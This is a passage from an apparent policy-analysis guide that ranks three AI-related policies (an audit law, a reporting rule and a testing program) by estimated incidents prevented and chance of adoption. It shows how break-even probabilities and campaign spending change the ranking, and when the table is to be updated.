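- **Judges of adoption:** eight forecasters of legislation, on December 1, 2026. They read the bills but did not see the effect estimates.
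- **Place, period and effort:** adoption by the national legislature before 2030, with campaigning at its present level.
- **Policies left out:** a ban on training the largest models, because nobody had drafted one. The analyst removed nothing for lack of political support.

| | A: audit law | B: reporting rule | C: testing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents prevented per 100 (95% range) | 10 (1 to 19) | 2 (1 to 3) | 8 (4 to 12) |
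| **Effect-only order** | **1** | **3** | **2** |
| Chance of adoption (range) | 20% (10% to 29%) | 80% (70% to 90%) | 30% (20% to 40%) |
| Main obstacle | Four votes short in the upper house | No organized opponents | No money in the budget |
| Expected value | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| **Adjusted order** | **2** | **3** | **1** |
| Chance at which its place changes | First above 24%, third below 16% | None (ties with A at 100%) | Second below 25%, third below 20% |
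| Chance with $1 million more for a campaign | 25% | 82% | 33% |

The row of changing places gives the break-even probabilities, with the other two policies held at their central estimates. Reasonable forecasts for A run from 10% to 29%, so A could be first, second or third in the adjusted order. The effect-only order is uncertain too, since only C's lead over B is larger than the likely errors. An analyst should print that warning next to the order, because many readers will look at the ranks and skip the ranges.

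### How three readers would use it

A legislator with the deciding vote on each bill can ignore the chances of adoption. The estimated effects of A and C are too close to rank, so she should vote for both if she can. If she can support only one, she might choose A for its higher central estimate or C because even the low end of its range is 4 incidents prevented. For a legislator who is one of the four votes A still needs, the 20% chance of adoption is partly a forecast of her own decision.

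The last row is the relevant one for a campaigner with $1 million. Spending it on A would prevent 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 incidents in expectation, against 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 for C and 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 for B. A is therefore the best use of the money, although C leads the adjusted order. This holds as long as the campaign raises A's chance by more than 2.4 percentage points and the other estimates are right. The obstacle row suggests spending the money on persuading a few members of the upper house.

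A public body should publish the whole table and keep all three policies on its shortlist. If a minister asks which is best, officials can ask whether she controls enough votes to pass A. If she does, the 20% forecast no longer applies. A one-page summary that shows only one of the two rankings should state whether that ranking allows for the chance of adoption. If it does, the label helps keep readers from discounting for that chance a second time.

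### When to update the table

An analyst should change the effect row only after learning something about the policy, the harm, the baseline or compliance. Suppose a trial finds that auditors miss half of the flaws they were expected to catch, and A's effect falls from 10 to 5. A would drop to second in the effect-only order. If its chance of adoption stayed the same, its expected value would fall to 1.0 and it would drop to third in the adjusted order.

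An election, a committee vote or a company's change of position is a reason to revise a policy's chance of adoption. If an election gave policy A the four votes it lacked and raised its chance of adoption to 50%, its effect would still be 10, but its expected value would rise to 5.0 and it would rank first on both measures.

An amendment to a bill can change both its effect and feasibility numbers, so the amended bill needs its own column. If the analyst overwrote the original column, readers couldn't see how much effect the sponsors had given up.

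The forecasts also go out of date when nothing happens, because less time remains before the deadline. If A's chance is spread evenly over the three years, a year without adoption lowers it from 20% to about 14%. A should not move to third place, even though 14% is below the old threshold of 16%, because B's chance would also have fallen, from 80% to about 66%, and A's new threshold would be about 13%. The analyst should therefore revise all the forecasts on the same date.
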